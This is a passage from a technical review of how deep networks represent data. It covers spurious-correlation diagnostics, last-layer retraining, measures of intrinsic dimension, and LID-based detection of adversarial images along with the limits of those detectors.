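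| Classifier | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Final embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Linear | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Cosine | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| DN4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 |

In the smaller network, Conv64F, the gap was 5 to 8 points after the first convolutional layer and 5 to 10 points across the intermediate layers. In the ResNet-12, the gap was much smaller with one example per class, at most 3.2 points in the intermediate blocks. Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples, since five recordings with consistent backgrounds give a classifier more opportunity to rely on the backgrounds.

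They conclude that networks encode the spurious correlation from the earliest stage and that its effect grows with depth. The growth is less certain than it seems, because overall accuracy grows too. The prototype classifier's matched accuracy rose from 47% at the first block to 79% at the end, but the background's effect didn't grow relative to it. The gap was 14% of matched accuracy at the first block and 13% at the end. With DN4, the gap was smaller at the end than at any earlier block.

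The gap at the first block is also weak evidence of learning. The background is part of the recording, so if a test recording has a different background from the examples of its class, its first-layer activations will probably be further from theirs, even in an untrained network. Running the same test on an untrained network, or on the network's input, would show how much of the early gap comes from training.

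### Searching for suspicious units

Researchers can measure a layer-by-layer gap only if they already know the spurious feature. They can also examine what individual units respond to, which may reveal features that nobody suspected.

Singla and Feizi examined the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because units in robust networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. The layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked the units by importance. A unit's importance for a class is its average activation on images the network assigns to that class, multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class's score. For example, if a unit that responds to water has an average activation of 2 on images the network classifies as "drake" and a weight of 0.5 for that class, it adds 1 on average to the "drake" score.

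Singla and Feizi took the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each unit, five crowd workers saw the images that activated it most, with heatmaps, and decided whether it responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. Majority votes marked 160 of the 1,160 units as spurious, across 93 classes. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The list could still be missing half or more of the spurious units, because they were more common at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, and Singla and Feizi didn't look below rank five.

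To test whether a standard ResNet-50 depends on the same features, they added mild noise to the image regions containing them. Without noise, the network correctly classified 95.4% of a set of drake pictures. Accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points with noise on spurious regions such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points with noise on core regions such as the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

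The noise test links the features to the network's answers, which the human labels alone can't do. But the units belong to a different network from the one tested, so the experiment shows which image features the standard ResNet-50 uses but not where it encodes them. The method also depends on heatmaps, and Singla and Feizi note that it may miss features that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

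Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, search for suspicious units without using any images from a dataset. For each unit in a layer, they start from random noise and adjust it until the unit responds strongly. They repeat this several times, then record how strongly every unit in the layer responds to the resulting images, on average. This gives one response vector r per unit, and the distance between units i and j is

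d = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2)

Suppose a layer has three units, with response vectors (10, 8, 0), (8, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The first two are about 0.11 apart because images made for one also activate the other. The third is 0.71 from both, so it is an outlier, and a person would inspect the images made for it.

Working without a dataset helps when the training data are secret. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit in CLIP that responds to *Star Wars*. The ImageNet images that activate it most are misleading because ImageNet lacks suitable pictures, but the generated images show the concept.

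*DORA: Exploring Outlier Representations in Deep Neural Networks* reports that outlying units often represent unwanted concepts, though some represent unusual but relevant ones. The method relies on a spurious feature being unlike everything else in the layer, which is plausible for a watermark. But grass is a core feature of some ImageNet pictures and resembles many other features, so a unit that makes the network confuse pasture with cows might not be an outlier. DORA's distances between units can still help in such cases by showing which classes have become associated. In a ResNet-18, for example, the output units for "fountain" and "fireboat" were close together, possibly because both respond to jets of water.

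### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still detect the type of bird. Suppose its penultimate layer has a bird unit b, which is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a background unit g, which is 1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer computes b + 2g, and the network answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. For a waterbird on land, this gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is wrong. If the last layer computed 2b + 0.1g instead, the result would be 1.9 and the answer would be right, with the same values of b and g.

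Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether real networks can be repaired this way. They trained each network normally, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small held-out dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature was equally common. The earlier layers stayed fixed.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
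|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence relations (MultiNLI) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it mostly reflects the common combinations, for which the spurious feature had been useful. On three of the four tasks, the new last layer roughly matched or beat Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it gets wrong. On the fourth, MultiNLI, Group DRO was 3 points better.

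The core features must therefore be present in the penultimate layer, in a form that a linear classifier can use. Much of the reliance on the spurious feature is in the weights applied to this layer. Pretraining might have supplied the core features in all four networks, which started from weights trained on large general datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same thing in networks trained from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Murali and colleagues. When an MNIST digit in the top half always matched the label during training, the network misclassified every picture in its worst group of mismatched pictures. A linear probe on its last convolutional layer could still identify the item of clothing in the bottom half with high accuracy.

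Retraining the last layer worked much less well when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit always matched the label, perhaps because the network could fit the training labels without learning the harder feature. It also did less to correct an ImageNet network's preference for texture over shape. On pictures where the two conflict, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Most of the preference for texture evidently lies in the earlier layers.

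Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. They conclude that it can raise accuracy in the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. In the two-unit example, the background unit remains active after retraining, so any weight left on it can still affect the answer.

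More recent results from large audio models also point to the read-out. Abu Ayoub and colleagues used four models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Audio, as fixed encoders. With five examples per class, the prototype classifier lost 8 to 13 points when the backgrounds shifted. Proto-LP, which also uses similarities among the unlabelled test recordings, lost 1.5 to 2.6 points with the same encoders. Because Proto-LP has this extra information, the comparison isolates the effect of the read-out less cleanly than retraining a last layer does.

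Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the activation vectors. In the smaller networks, adding a background shortened the vectors considerably but barely changed their direction. A cosine classifier ignores length, so if this explanation is right, it should lose much less accuracy than the prototype classifier. With the large encoders, it lost about as much (9 to 12 points), so length can't be the main cause there.

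Retraining late layers helps much more with spurious features than it did with adversarial attacks in Siddiqui and Breuel's CIFAR-10 experiments. Spurious features, such as the water behind a landbird, don't change in response to the new weights as an attack can, so lowering the weight on them can be enough.

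## Measuring the dimensionality of a representation

A layer may have thousands of units, but its activations for a collection of images usually vary in far fewer independent ways. Researchers have to decide how to count these dimensions before they can test whether robust networks use fewer of them than standard networks. Some measures count the directions in which the activations vary. Others estimate the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate an activation on the surface where the activations lie, even if that surface is curved. The two kinds of measure can give very different values for the same activations.

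### Directions of variance

To count directions, researchers record a layer's activations for many inputs, subtract the average activation, and compute the covariance matrix of what remains. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. The participation ratio summarises the eigenvalues in a single number:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

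Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. The ratio is below 3 because one of the three directions carries most of the variance. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D.

The rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero, is a stricter count. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the rank is too sensitive to tiny eigenvalues. In the example, a fourth eigenvalue of 0.01 would raise the rank from 3 to 4 but the participation ratio only from 2 to 2.007.

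*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes the effective rank, which is calculated from singular values. For centred activations, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives its share p, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p). In the example, the singular values are in the ratio 2:1:1, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 2.83. This is higher than the participation ratio partly because the square roots are more even than the eigenvalues.

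A third option is to measure how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If the n-th largest eigenvalue λ is proportional to n^(−α), then α is the power-law exponent of the spectrum, and a plot of log λ against log n is a straight line with slope −α. Eigenvalues of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on have an exponent of 2. In a layer with 1,000 eigenvalues, the participation ratio is 1,000 when α is 0, about 34 when α is 1, and 2.5 when α is 2. With α still at 1, widening the layer to 10,000 eigenvalues raises the participation ratio to 58.

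Published exponents aren't always comparable. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses a theory about the eigenvalues of a layer's weight matrix, not those of its activations. The theory also uses the exponent of the eigenvalues' density, which describes how rare large eigenvalues are. That exponent equals 1 + 1/α, so a spectrum that falls faster has a lower density exponent. The theory's ideal value of 2 corresponds to an α of 1.

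### Coordinates on a curved surface

Suppose a layer has two units and its activations are spread evenly around a circle. The variance is the same in both directions, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 2. But a single number, the angle, specifies any position on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

The gap can be much larger. In a layer of 100 units, the activations (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) trace a one-dimensional closed curve that spans all 100 dimensions as t varies. The reverse can also happen. A filled ellipse much longer than it is wide is two-dimensional, but almost all its variance is in one direction.

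| Shape of the activations | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3 |
| Circle in a plane | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed curve through 100 directions | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Filled ellipse with variances 100 and 1 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 2 |

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2 in one dimension, 4 in two and 2^d in d. In high dimensions, most of the volume is therefore close to the ball's surface, and a point's nearest neighbour tends to be almost as far away as its second-nearest. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate, or TwoNN, uses this fact:

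1. For each activation, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Take the logarithm of r₂/r₁.
3. Average these logarithms over all the activations and take the reciprocal.

If the average is 0.05, the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, and the estimated dimension is 1/0.05 = 20. An average of 1 would give a dimension of 1. The method assumes activations are evenly spread around each point. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) explains that using only two neighbours limits the effect of uneven density.

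Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same idea to one point, using more of its neighbours. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / ((1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ))

For distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.223, −0.105 and 0. Their average is −0.11, so the LID is about 9. Schulte and Rügamer give a version that divides by k − 1 instead of k, which lowers the estimate to about 6. With 20 neighbours, this choice changes the estimate by only about 5%.

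### Four objects with a dimension

Studies of robustness apply these measures to four different objects:

- **A layer's representation of clean data.** There is one point per image, and the measure describes how the layer arranges ordinary images.
- **The differences between clean and perturbed activations.** Each point is the shift that an attack causes in one image's activation, so the measure describes how many directions the attack uses across many images.
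- **The neighbourhood of one input.** LID measures how the activations of other inputs are arranged around it.
- **The region of input space that a network assigns to a class.** The points are images instead of activations, and most of them may look like noise to a person.

A result about one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. If an attack shifts every image's activation by the same vector, the differences between clean and attacked activations don't vary at all, even if the clean representation has 20 dimensions. If the attack instead shifts each activation in its own random direction, the differences could span all of the layer's dimensions without any change to the clean representation.

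The size of activation shifts doesn't determine how many directions they span. *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare the activations of images before and after blurring. This measures how much each activation turned, but two activations can turn by the same angle in the same direction or in perpendicular directions.

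A neighbourhood can also have a higher dimension than the groups around it. Ma and colleagues expect this for an attacked input, because its neighbours are likely to come from more than one class.

The region assigned to a class differs most from the other three. Suppose a network's last hidden layer places all clean pictures of cats along a line, so their representation is one-dimensional. The region that the network confidently labels "cat" still extends in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, because a small enough change to any pixel leaves the confidence almost unchanged. Strictly, every such region therefore has the same dimension, in robust and standard networks alike. The regions can differ in how far they extend in each direction, which affects the participation ratio. The figure of about 3,060 from Salvatore and colleagues describes a region of this kind, not the activations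 of any layer.

### The usual profile over depth

In the best-known result on clean data, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found that the estimated dimension of the representation rises and then falls through the layers of trained image classifiers (*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*). The estimates were orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in each layer, and the estimate for the last hidden layer predicted the network's accuracy on test images.

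Ansuini and colleagues didn't find the same results in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels, so the architecture alone can't explain them. They also didn't find these results with linear measures such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. They concluded that networks that generalise well represent their data on low-dimensional surfaces that may be curved.

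Huang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in dimension in 2026 when they applied TwoNN to two large vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP. They interpret the rise as early layers generating features and the fall as later layers selecting the useful ones. This led them to use the middle layers to detect AI-generated images, because the effects of blurring differed most between real and generated images there. Their results support using a middle layer for detection, but they don't show that its higher dimension is why it works, because the detector uses only cosine similarity.

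The profile also appears outside image networks. Chun and colleagues measured the participation ratio in the language model Llama 3, using the last word fragment of each sentence, and it also rose towards the middle layers and then fell. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports the same shape along four areas of the rat's visual cortex. The ranking of these areas by estimated dimension stayed stable however many of the recorded neurons the analysis included.

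The estimated dimension does not always rise in the early layers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) reports that it only decreased with depth in convolutional networks trained on artificial hierarchical data. Hadfield proposed a new measure, based on the spread of the data along different directions, that decreased through the layers of the language model BERT and a small DeepSeek model. The early rise may therefore depend on both the data and the measure.

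### Sample size, noise and scale

A limited sample makes the participation ratio too low. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation for P inputs and Q recorded units:

1 / PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

The approximation assumes that all three quantities are large and that the activation vectors have similar lengths. In brain recordings, Q matters because researchers can observe only some of the neurons. In an artificial network they can record every unit, so the number of inputs is the main problem. With 500 images, a true participation ratio of 50 is measured as about 45 and a true ratio of 1,000 as about 333, so a twentyfold difference between two layers would look about sevenfold.

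The bias arises because the usual calculation compares inputs in pairs and includes pairs of each input with itself, which inflate the denominator. Chun and colleagues correct for this by averaging only over distinct inputs and, where necessary, distinct units. In artificial data with 50 dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. In Llama 3, the uncorrected estimate from a tenth of the sentences was much too low but preserved the overall pattern across layers.

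Noise has the opposite effect. If it adds a little variance in every direction, the participation ratio rises even though the underlying structure hasn't changed. For example, if a layer of 100 units has only three nonzero eigenvalues, 4, 1 and 1, adding noise with a variance of 0.1 in every direction raises the participation ratio from 2 to 12.7. In a layer of 1,000 units, the same noise would raise it to 385, so a small amount of noise can greatly inflate the ratio in a wide layer.

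This matters when researchers compare networks, because the noise may differ between them. In the language models studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the noise came from averaging each word fragment's activations over a limited number of contexts. The variation between contexts that causes this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs and tended to be larger in better models, so a comparison could mistake it for a higher dimension. The paper removes the noise by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between the halves, since their errors are independent.

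TwoNN is particularly vulnerable to noise because it uses the shortest distances between activations, where noise can be larger than the real differences. When Chun and colleagues tested it on noisy artificial data, it considerably overestimated the true dimension. A local version of their corrected participation ratio recovered the true dimension when calculated over small enough neighbourhoods.

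The estimated dimension can also depend on the scale of measurement. A hair looks one-dimensional from a distance but is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its width. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version called Gride that can compare more distant neighbours, such as the second and fourth. Using more distant neighbours makes the estimate more robust to noise and shows how it changes with distance.

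Multiplying all the activations in a layer by 10 changes none of these measures of dimension, but stretching only one direction does. A layer can therefore lower the measured dimension without discarding any information. For example, if the next layer multiplies the direction with variance 4 by 10, the eigenvalues become 400, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.01. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* notes that estimates of intrinsic dimension can also fall to 1 if one coordinate is stretched far enough.

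The neighbour methods also need very large samples in high dimensions. If each coordinate's range is divided into tenths, putting about one point in each resulting cell takes 100 points in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Real datasets are far smaller, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their TwoNN figures for high-dimensional regions as lower bounds. For the class regions of the standard CIFAR-10 network, the TwoNN estimate is about 500, a sixth of the participation ratio.

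Schulte and Rügamer tested this underestimation on sets of 5,000 points drawn evenly from balls of known dimension. Both TwoNN and the version that uses more neighbours underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Placing 50-dimensional data in larger spaces hardly changed the estimates, which suggests that layer width affects these methods much less than it affects a noisy participation ratio.

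### Can the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise through the layers of most networks. They conclude that it is a mistake to trust how the estimates change from layer to layer, as researchers have often done even while accepting that the estimates are too low.

Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which TwoNN, Gride and LID-type estimators aim to measure. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that an activation lies within distance r of x. In d dimensions, this probability shrinks roughly in proportion to r^d as r gets smaller, so the dimension is

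d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r approaches 0

A layer f is called Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L, like the factor σ in the earlier bound for ReLU networks. Most layers are Lipschitz, including convolutions, ReLU units, pooling and the usual kinds of normalisation. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs stay within a bounded range.

Every activation within r of x must therefore end up within L · r of f(x), so the ball around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball around x. If the probability around x shrinks like r², the probability around f(x) can't shrink any faster, and the dimension there is at most 2. Since a layer can't raise this kind of dimension, the early rise in the profile must come from a change in the estimates' error between layers.

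Schulte and Rügamer checked whether mixing several classes could account for the rise, but it still appeared when they analysed the images of one ImageNet class at a time. They also found it in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The contradiction is even sharper for language models because a finite vocabulary allows only a countable set of finite prompts. The possible activations are therefore separate points with a pointwise dimension of 0 in every layer.

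In the early layers of the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimated dimensionality. For example, neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.2 give an estimate of 1/log(1.2), or about 5.5. If both distances grow by 2, to 3.0 and 3.2, the estimate rises to about 15.5.

Layer width can't be the cause, because each of these language models has 4,096 units in every hidden layer, and the average angle between activations hardly changed with depth. Schulte and Rügamer found that activations became longer and suggest that this drives the growth in distances. But lengthening every activation by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged, so the activations must also have spread into new directions or become more evenly distributed. In the convolutional networks, activations mostly became shorter with depth.

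Their more convincing candidate is the entropy of the eigenvalues, −Σ p log p, where p is each eigenvalue's share of the total. It is higher when the variance is spread more evenly over more directions. In the language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, the entropy rose and fell much as the estimated dimension did. This seems to contradict Ansuini and colleagues' finding that linear measures miss the profile, since entropy is a linear measure. The two results may differ because they are based on different linear measures. The evidence for the connection is also only that the curves look alike, which doesn't show that changes in entropy cause the changes in the estimates.

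The theorem may undermine the estimates less than Schulte and Rügamer suggest. It concerns the limit as distances approach zero, while a sample of a few hundred images contains only much larger distances. For example, a layer could turn a circle into the closed curve through 100 directions described earlier. The intrinsic dimension would stay at 1, but in a sparse sample, a point's nearest neighbours might not be the next points along the curve. The estimate could then rise because the activations do spread through more directions at the distances between the sampled images. The strict dimension is also 0 for every language model, which suggests that the limit isn't the most useful quantity for comparing networks.

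Schulte and Rügamer don't dispute the earlier measurements. They treat the recurring profile as a real geometric property of trained networks and propose interpreting it as a change in how variance is distributed over directions. The theorem also doesn't affect Ansuini and colleagues' finding that the estimate for the last hidden layer predicts accuracy, because the estimate can be a useful predictor whatever it measures. Comparing a robust network with a standard one could be informative in the same way if the comparison used the same layer, images and estimator. But a lower estimate for the robust network wouldn't establish that its activations need fewer coordinates.

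## Local dimensionality around attacked inputs

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) gives a separate estimate for every input, so researchers can use it to compare attacked images with clean ones inside a single network. In 2018, Ma and colleagues found that attacked images had higher LID, especially in the deeper layers, and trained a detector on the difference. The detector worked well on the attacks they tried, but later tests showed that it misses many others.

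### An LID profile for each image

Ma and colleagues used small convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They kept the test images that each network classified correctly and divided them into batches of 100. They then processed each batch as follows:

1. Make an attacked copy of every image, and a noisy copy with a random change of the same size.
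2. Record the activations of all three versions at every layer.
3. At each layer, find the 20 clean images in the batch with the closest activations (30 for SVHN), and calculate LID from their distances.

This gives each image one LID value per layer. A logistic regression classifier then learned how to weight these values to detect attacked images. The noisy copies were labeled harmless, so the classifier couldn't succeed by flagging every disturbed image.

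The table gives the detector's AUC for separating attacked images from harmless ones, where guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 96.9% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| BIM, stopping once it succeeds | 99.6% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| BIM, always 50 steps | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels | 92.2% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
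| Carlini-Wagner | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.6% |

In all 15 cases, LID beat two existing measures: the density of clean activations nearby and the network's uncertainty when some of its units switch off at random. Ma and colleagues describe the margins as large, but on CIFAR-10, LID beat uncertainty by less than a point at detecting the BIM attack that stops early. More impressively, a CIFAR-10 detector trained only on the single-step attack scored between 82% and 93% on the other four.

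They also tried to detect the Carlini-Wagner attack using one layer at a time. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID distinguished attacked images only from the fully connected layers onwards, and most clearly at the last layer, which turns the class scores into probabilities. This resembles Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that the decoded class changes only near the output. The attack may still have affected the early layers. It moved CIFAR-10 images by an average Euclidean distance of only 0.37, while two unrelated photographs are many times further apart. A shift this small hardly changes the distances to an image's neighbours until later layers amplify it.

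### Why LID rises

Ma and colleagues assume that the clean images of a class lie on a surface with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel, so it will probably push the image off this surface into a space with many more dimensions. The attacked image stays close to its own class but also approaches another. Its neighbours therefore come from more than one surface, and together they spread over more dimensions than a clean image's neighbours.

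This is plausible, but the estimate can also rise when the neighbours don't spread over any new directions. Suppose a clean activation has three neighbours along a straight line, at distances 1, 2 and 3, giving it an LID of 2.0. If an attack moves it 3 units at right angles to the line, the distances become 3.2, 3.6 and 4.2, and LID rises to 6.6, although the neighbours still lie on one line. Moving away from the data makes the distances more even, much as Schulte and Rügamer found in the early layers of language models.

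Distance from the data may therefore account for much of the effect. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, argue that in models that link images and text, attacked images lie further on average from randomly chosen clean images than their unattacked versions do. Their detector can use plain distances instead of LID, and they report good results even against attacks adapted to it.

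Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a mathematical link between LID and the size of the perturbation. An attacker moves a clean point a to a new position b, and c is another clean point. Let s be the length of the move, y the distance from b to c, and F(r) the probability that a data point lies within distance r of b. If s is smaller than y, LID varies smoothly, and there are enough data, then

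ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s − η)

where η is a small positive number. The formula compares two balls around b. If the ball that reaches c is twice as wide as the one that reaches a, and contains eight times as much data, LID is about 3, because 2³ = 8.

The bounds alone don't imply Weerasinghe and colleagues' conclusion that larger perturbations go with higher LID. A longer move tends to bring y/s closer to 1, which shrinks the denominator, but it also brings F(s) closer to F(y), which shrinks the numerator. If F(r) is exactly proportional to r³, the formula gives about 3 however long the move is.

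The evidence for a rise therefore comes from their experiments. They moved 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images along the gradient, and the estimated LID and both bounds increased with the length of the move. However, they measured distances in pixel space, not between activations, and some moves were 2.5 times as long as the distance to the reference image. The bounds also become unstable for very short moves, and most attacks on images make moves that short.

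The derivation also doesn't require the perturbation to fool a network, so it would apply equally to random noise. But in Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the noisy copies had almost the same LID as clean images at the last layer. The higher LID of attacked images at that layer probably depends on the network amplifying attacks more than noise, as Rothauge and colleagues found in residual networks.

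### Confident attacks and attacks from another network

The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, which is the margin by which a wrong class's score must exceed the correct one's. Ma and colleagues trained their detector on attacks with κ at 0, which leaves an image just past the boundary between classes. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, raised κ as far as 40. They also tried EAD, a related attack that penalises the sum of the absolute changes as well. Each detector trained on the same attack and confidence level that it would face, which should have made its task easier. It detected the following shares of attacked images:

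| κ | Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | EAD, MNIST | EAD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 89.2% | 60.4% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 65.4% | 53.5% | 60.4% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 43.2% | 36.5% | 46.9% |
| 30 | 31.5% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| 40 | 48.9% | 40.4% | 45.6% | 41.3% |

Detection mostly got worse as attack confidence rose, although EAD already evaded the CIFAR-10 detector more than half the time at κ = 0. The AUC fell less, from 99% to 83% for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, so the profiles of confident attacks still contain some information useful for detection. Training on a mixture of all five confidence levels didn't help, and it cut the detection of Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 45%.

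Lu and colleagues note that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2018 that high-confidence attacked images can get past a detector trained only on low-confidence ones.

The small batches may help explain these failures. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so an image's 20 nearest neighbours usually include other classes even when the image is clean. Suppose that at the last layer, a clean image has ten neighbours at a distance of 0.1 and ten at 1. Its LID is about 0.9. A low-confidence attack leaves the image between two classes, with ten neighbours at 0.7 and ten at 0.8, and its LID rises to about 15. A high-confidence attack moves the image well into the wrong class, where it again has ten neighbours at 0.1 and ten at 1, so its LID returns to about 0.9.

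If so, high LID at the last layer may mainly indicate that the network is undecided between classes. This can't be the full explanation, because the 50-step BIM attack probably also moves images well past the boundary, and Ma and colleagues detected it almost perfectly. But BIM made much larger changes than Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 (average length 3.39 versus 0.37), so it may have pushed activations somewhere that clean images never reach.

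Lu and colleagues also computed attacks on one network and tried them on another. At κ = 40 on MNIST, the EAD images fooled the second network 98% of the time, and its detector flagged only 31% of them. On CIFAR-10, detection rates were between 1% and 23%, but this is weaker evidence against the detector because most of these attacks failed, and accepting an attacked image does little harm if it still receives the right label. Even at κ = 40, the second network classified 84% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly.

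Ma and colleagues had tested an attacker who knows about the detector. They added LID to the quantity that the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises, and the attack failed on at least 95.7% of 1,000 images from each dataset. The later results suggest that this attack was too weak. It was the ordinary low-confidence version and targeted LID at only one layer.

Their stated aim, however, was to characterise attacked inputs, not to offer LID as a defence. They hadn't tuned the attacks for maximum strength, and they left detectors that handle varying confidence to future work. The criticism still applies to this narrower aim, because high LID isn't a general property of attacked inputs if confident attacks can have the same LID profiles as clean images.

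### Speech, prompts and gradients

More recent studies have extended LID beyond image classifiers. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that the LID of whole prompts averaged 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. The LID of individual words didn't separate the two groups.

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks with ordinary noise of matched loudness in two 12-layer speech models. Both raised LID when they were loud. At low volume, noise left LID close to its clean values, but attacks still raised it in the early layers. In image classifiers, the clearest difference had been at the end of the network, so the depth at which LID reveals an attack doesn't generalize across models. The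 size of the increases is uncertain because Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues chose the number of neighbours partly by how much it made LID change.

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, measured the dimension of gradients instead of activations. For each image, they computed how the loss would change with each weight in the network's last layer, which gives one gradient vector per image. The gradients of attacked images had a lower intrinsic dimension than those of clean ones. They attribute this to attacked images lying in steep, narrow regions of the loss, which restrict the gradients to fewer directions. This doesn't contradict the higher LID of attacked images, because that is measured from the activations around one image, not the gradients of many images.

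Razmjoo and colleagues test a new image by adding its gradient to a set of clean gradients and estimating the dimension again. The detector flags the image if the result falls outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for clean images. It caught 92.7% to 100% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and 85.4% to 95.3% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. But these cut-offs exclude about a fifth of the clean images used to set them, and the paper doesn't report how many clean test images the detector wrongly flags.

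A more serious problem is that they calculate the gradient using the image's correct label, which nobody would know in practice. For the last layer's weights into class k, the gradient is (pₖ − tₖ) · h, where pₖ is the network's probability for the class, tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and h is the activation that enters the layer. The gradient is close to zero when the network is confidently right, because p nearly equals t, and large when an attack has fooled the network. The detector may therefore mostly measure whether the network's answer matches the correct label. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

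### A layer-wise statistic in standard and robust networks

In the master's thesis *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Rezaei (2026) also calculates one number per layer, but it is a "tail energy" rather than a dimension. Each layer stretches some directions more than others. An activation's tail energy is the sum of the squares of its components along the 100 least stretched of the directions retained for that layer.

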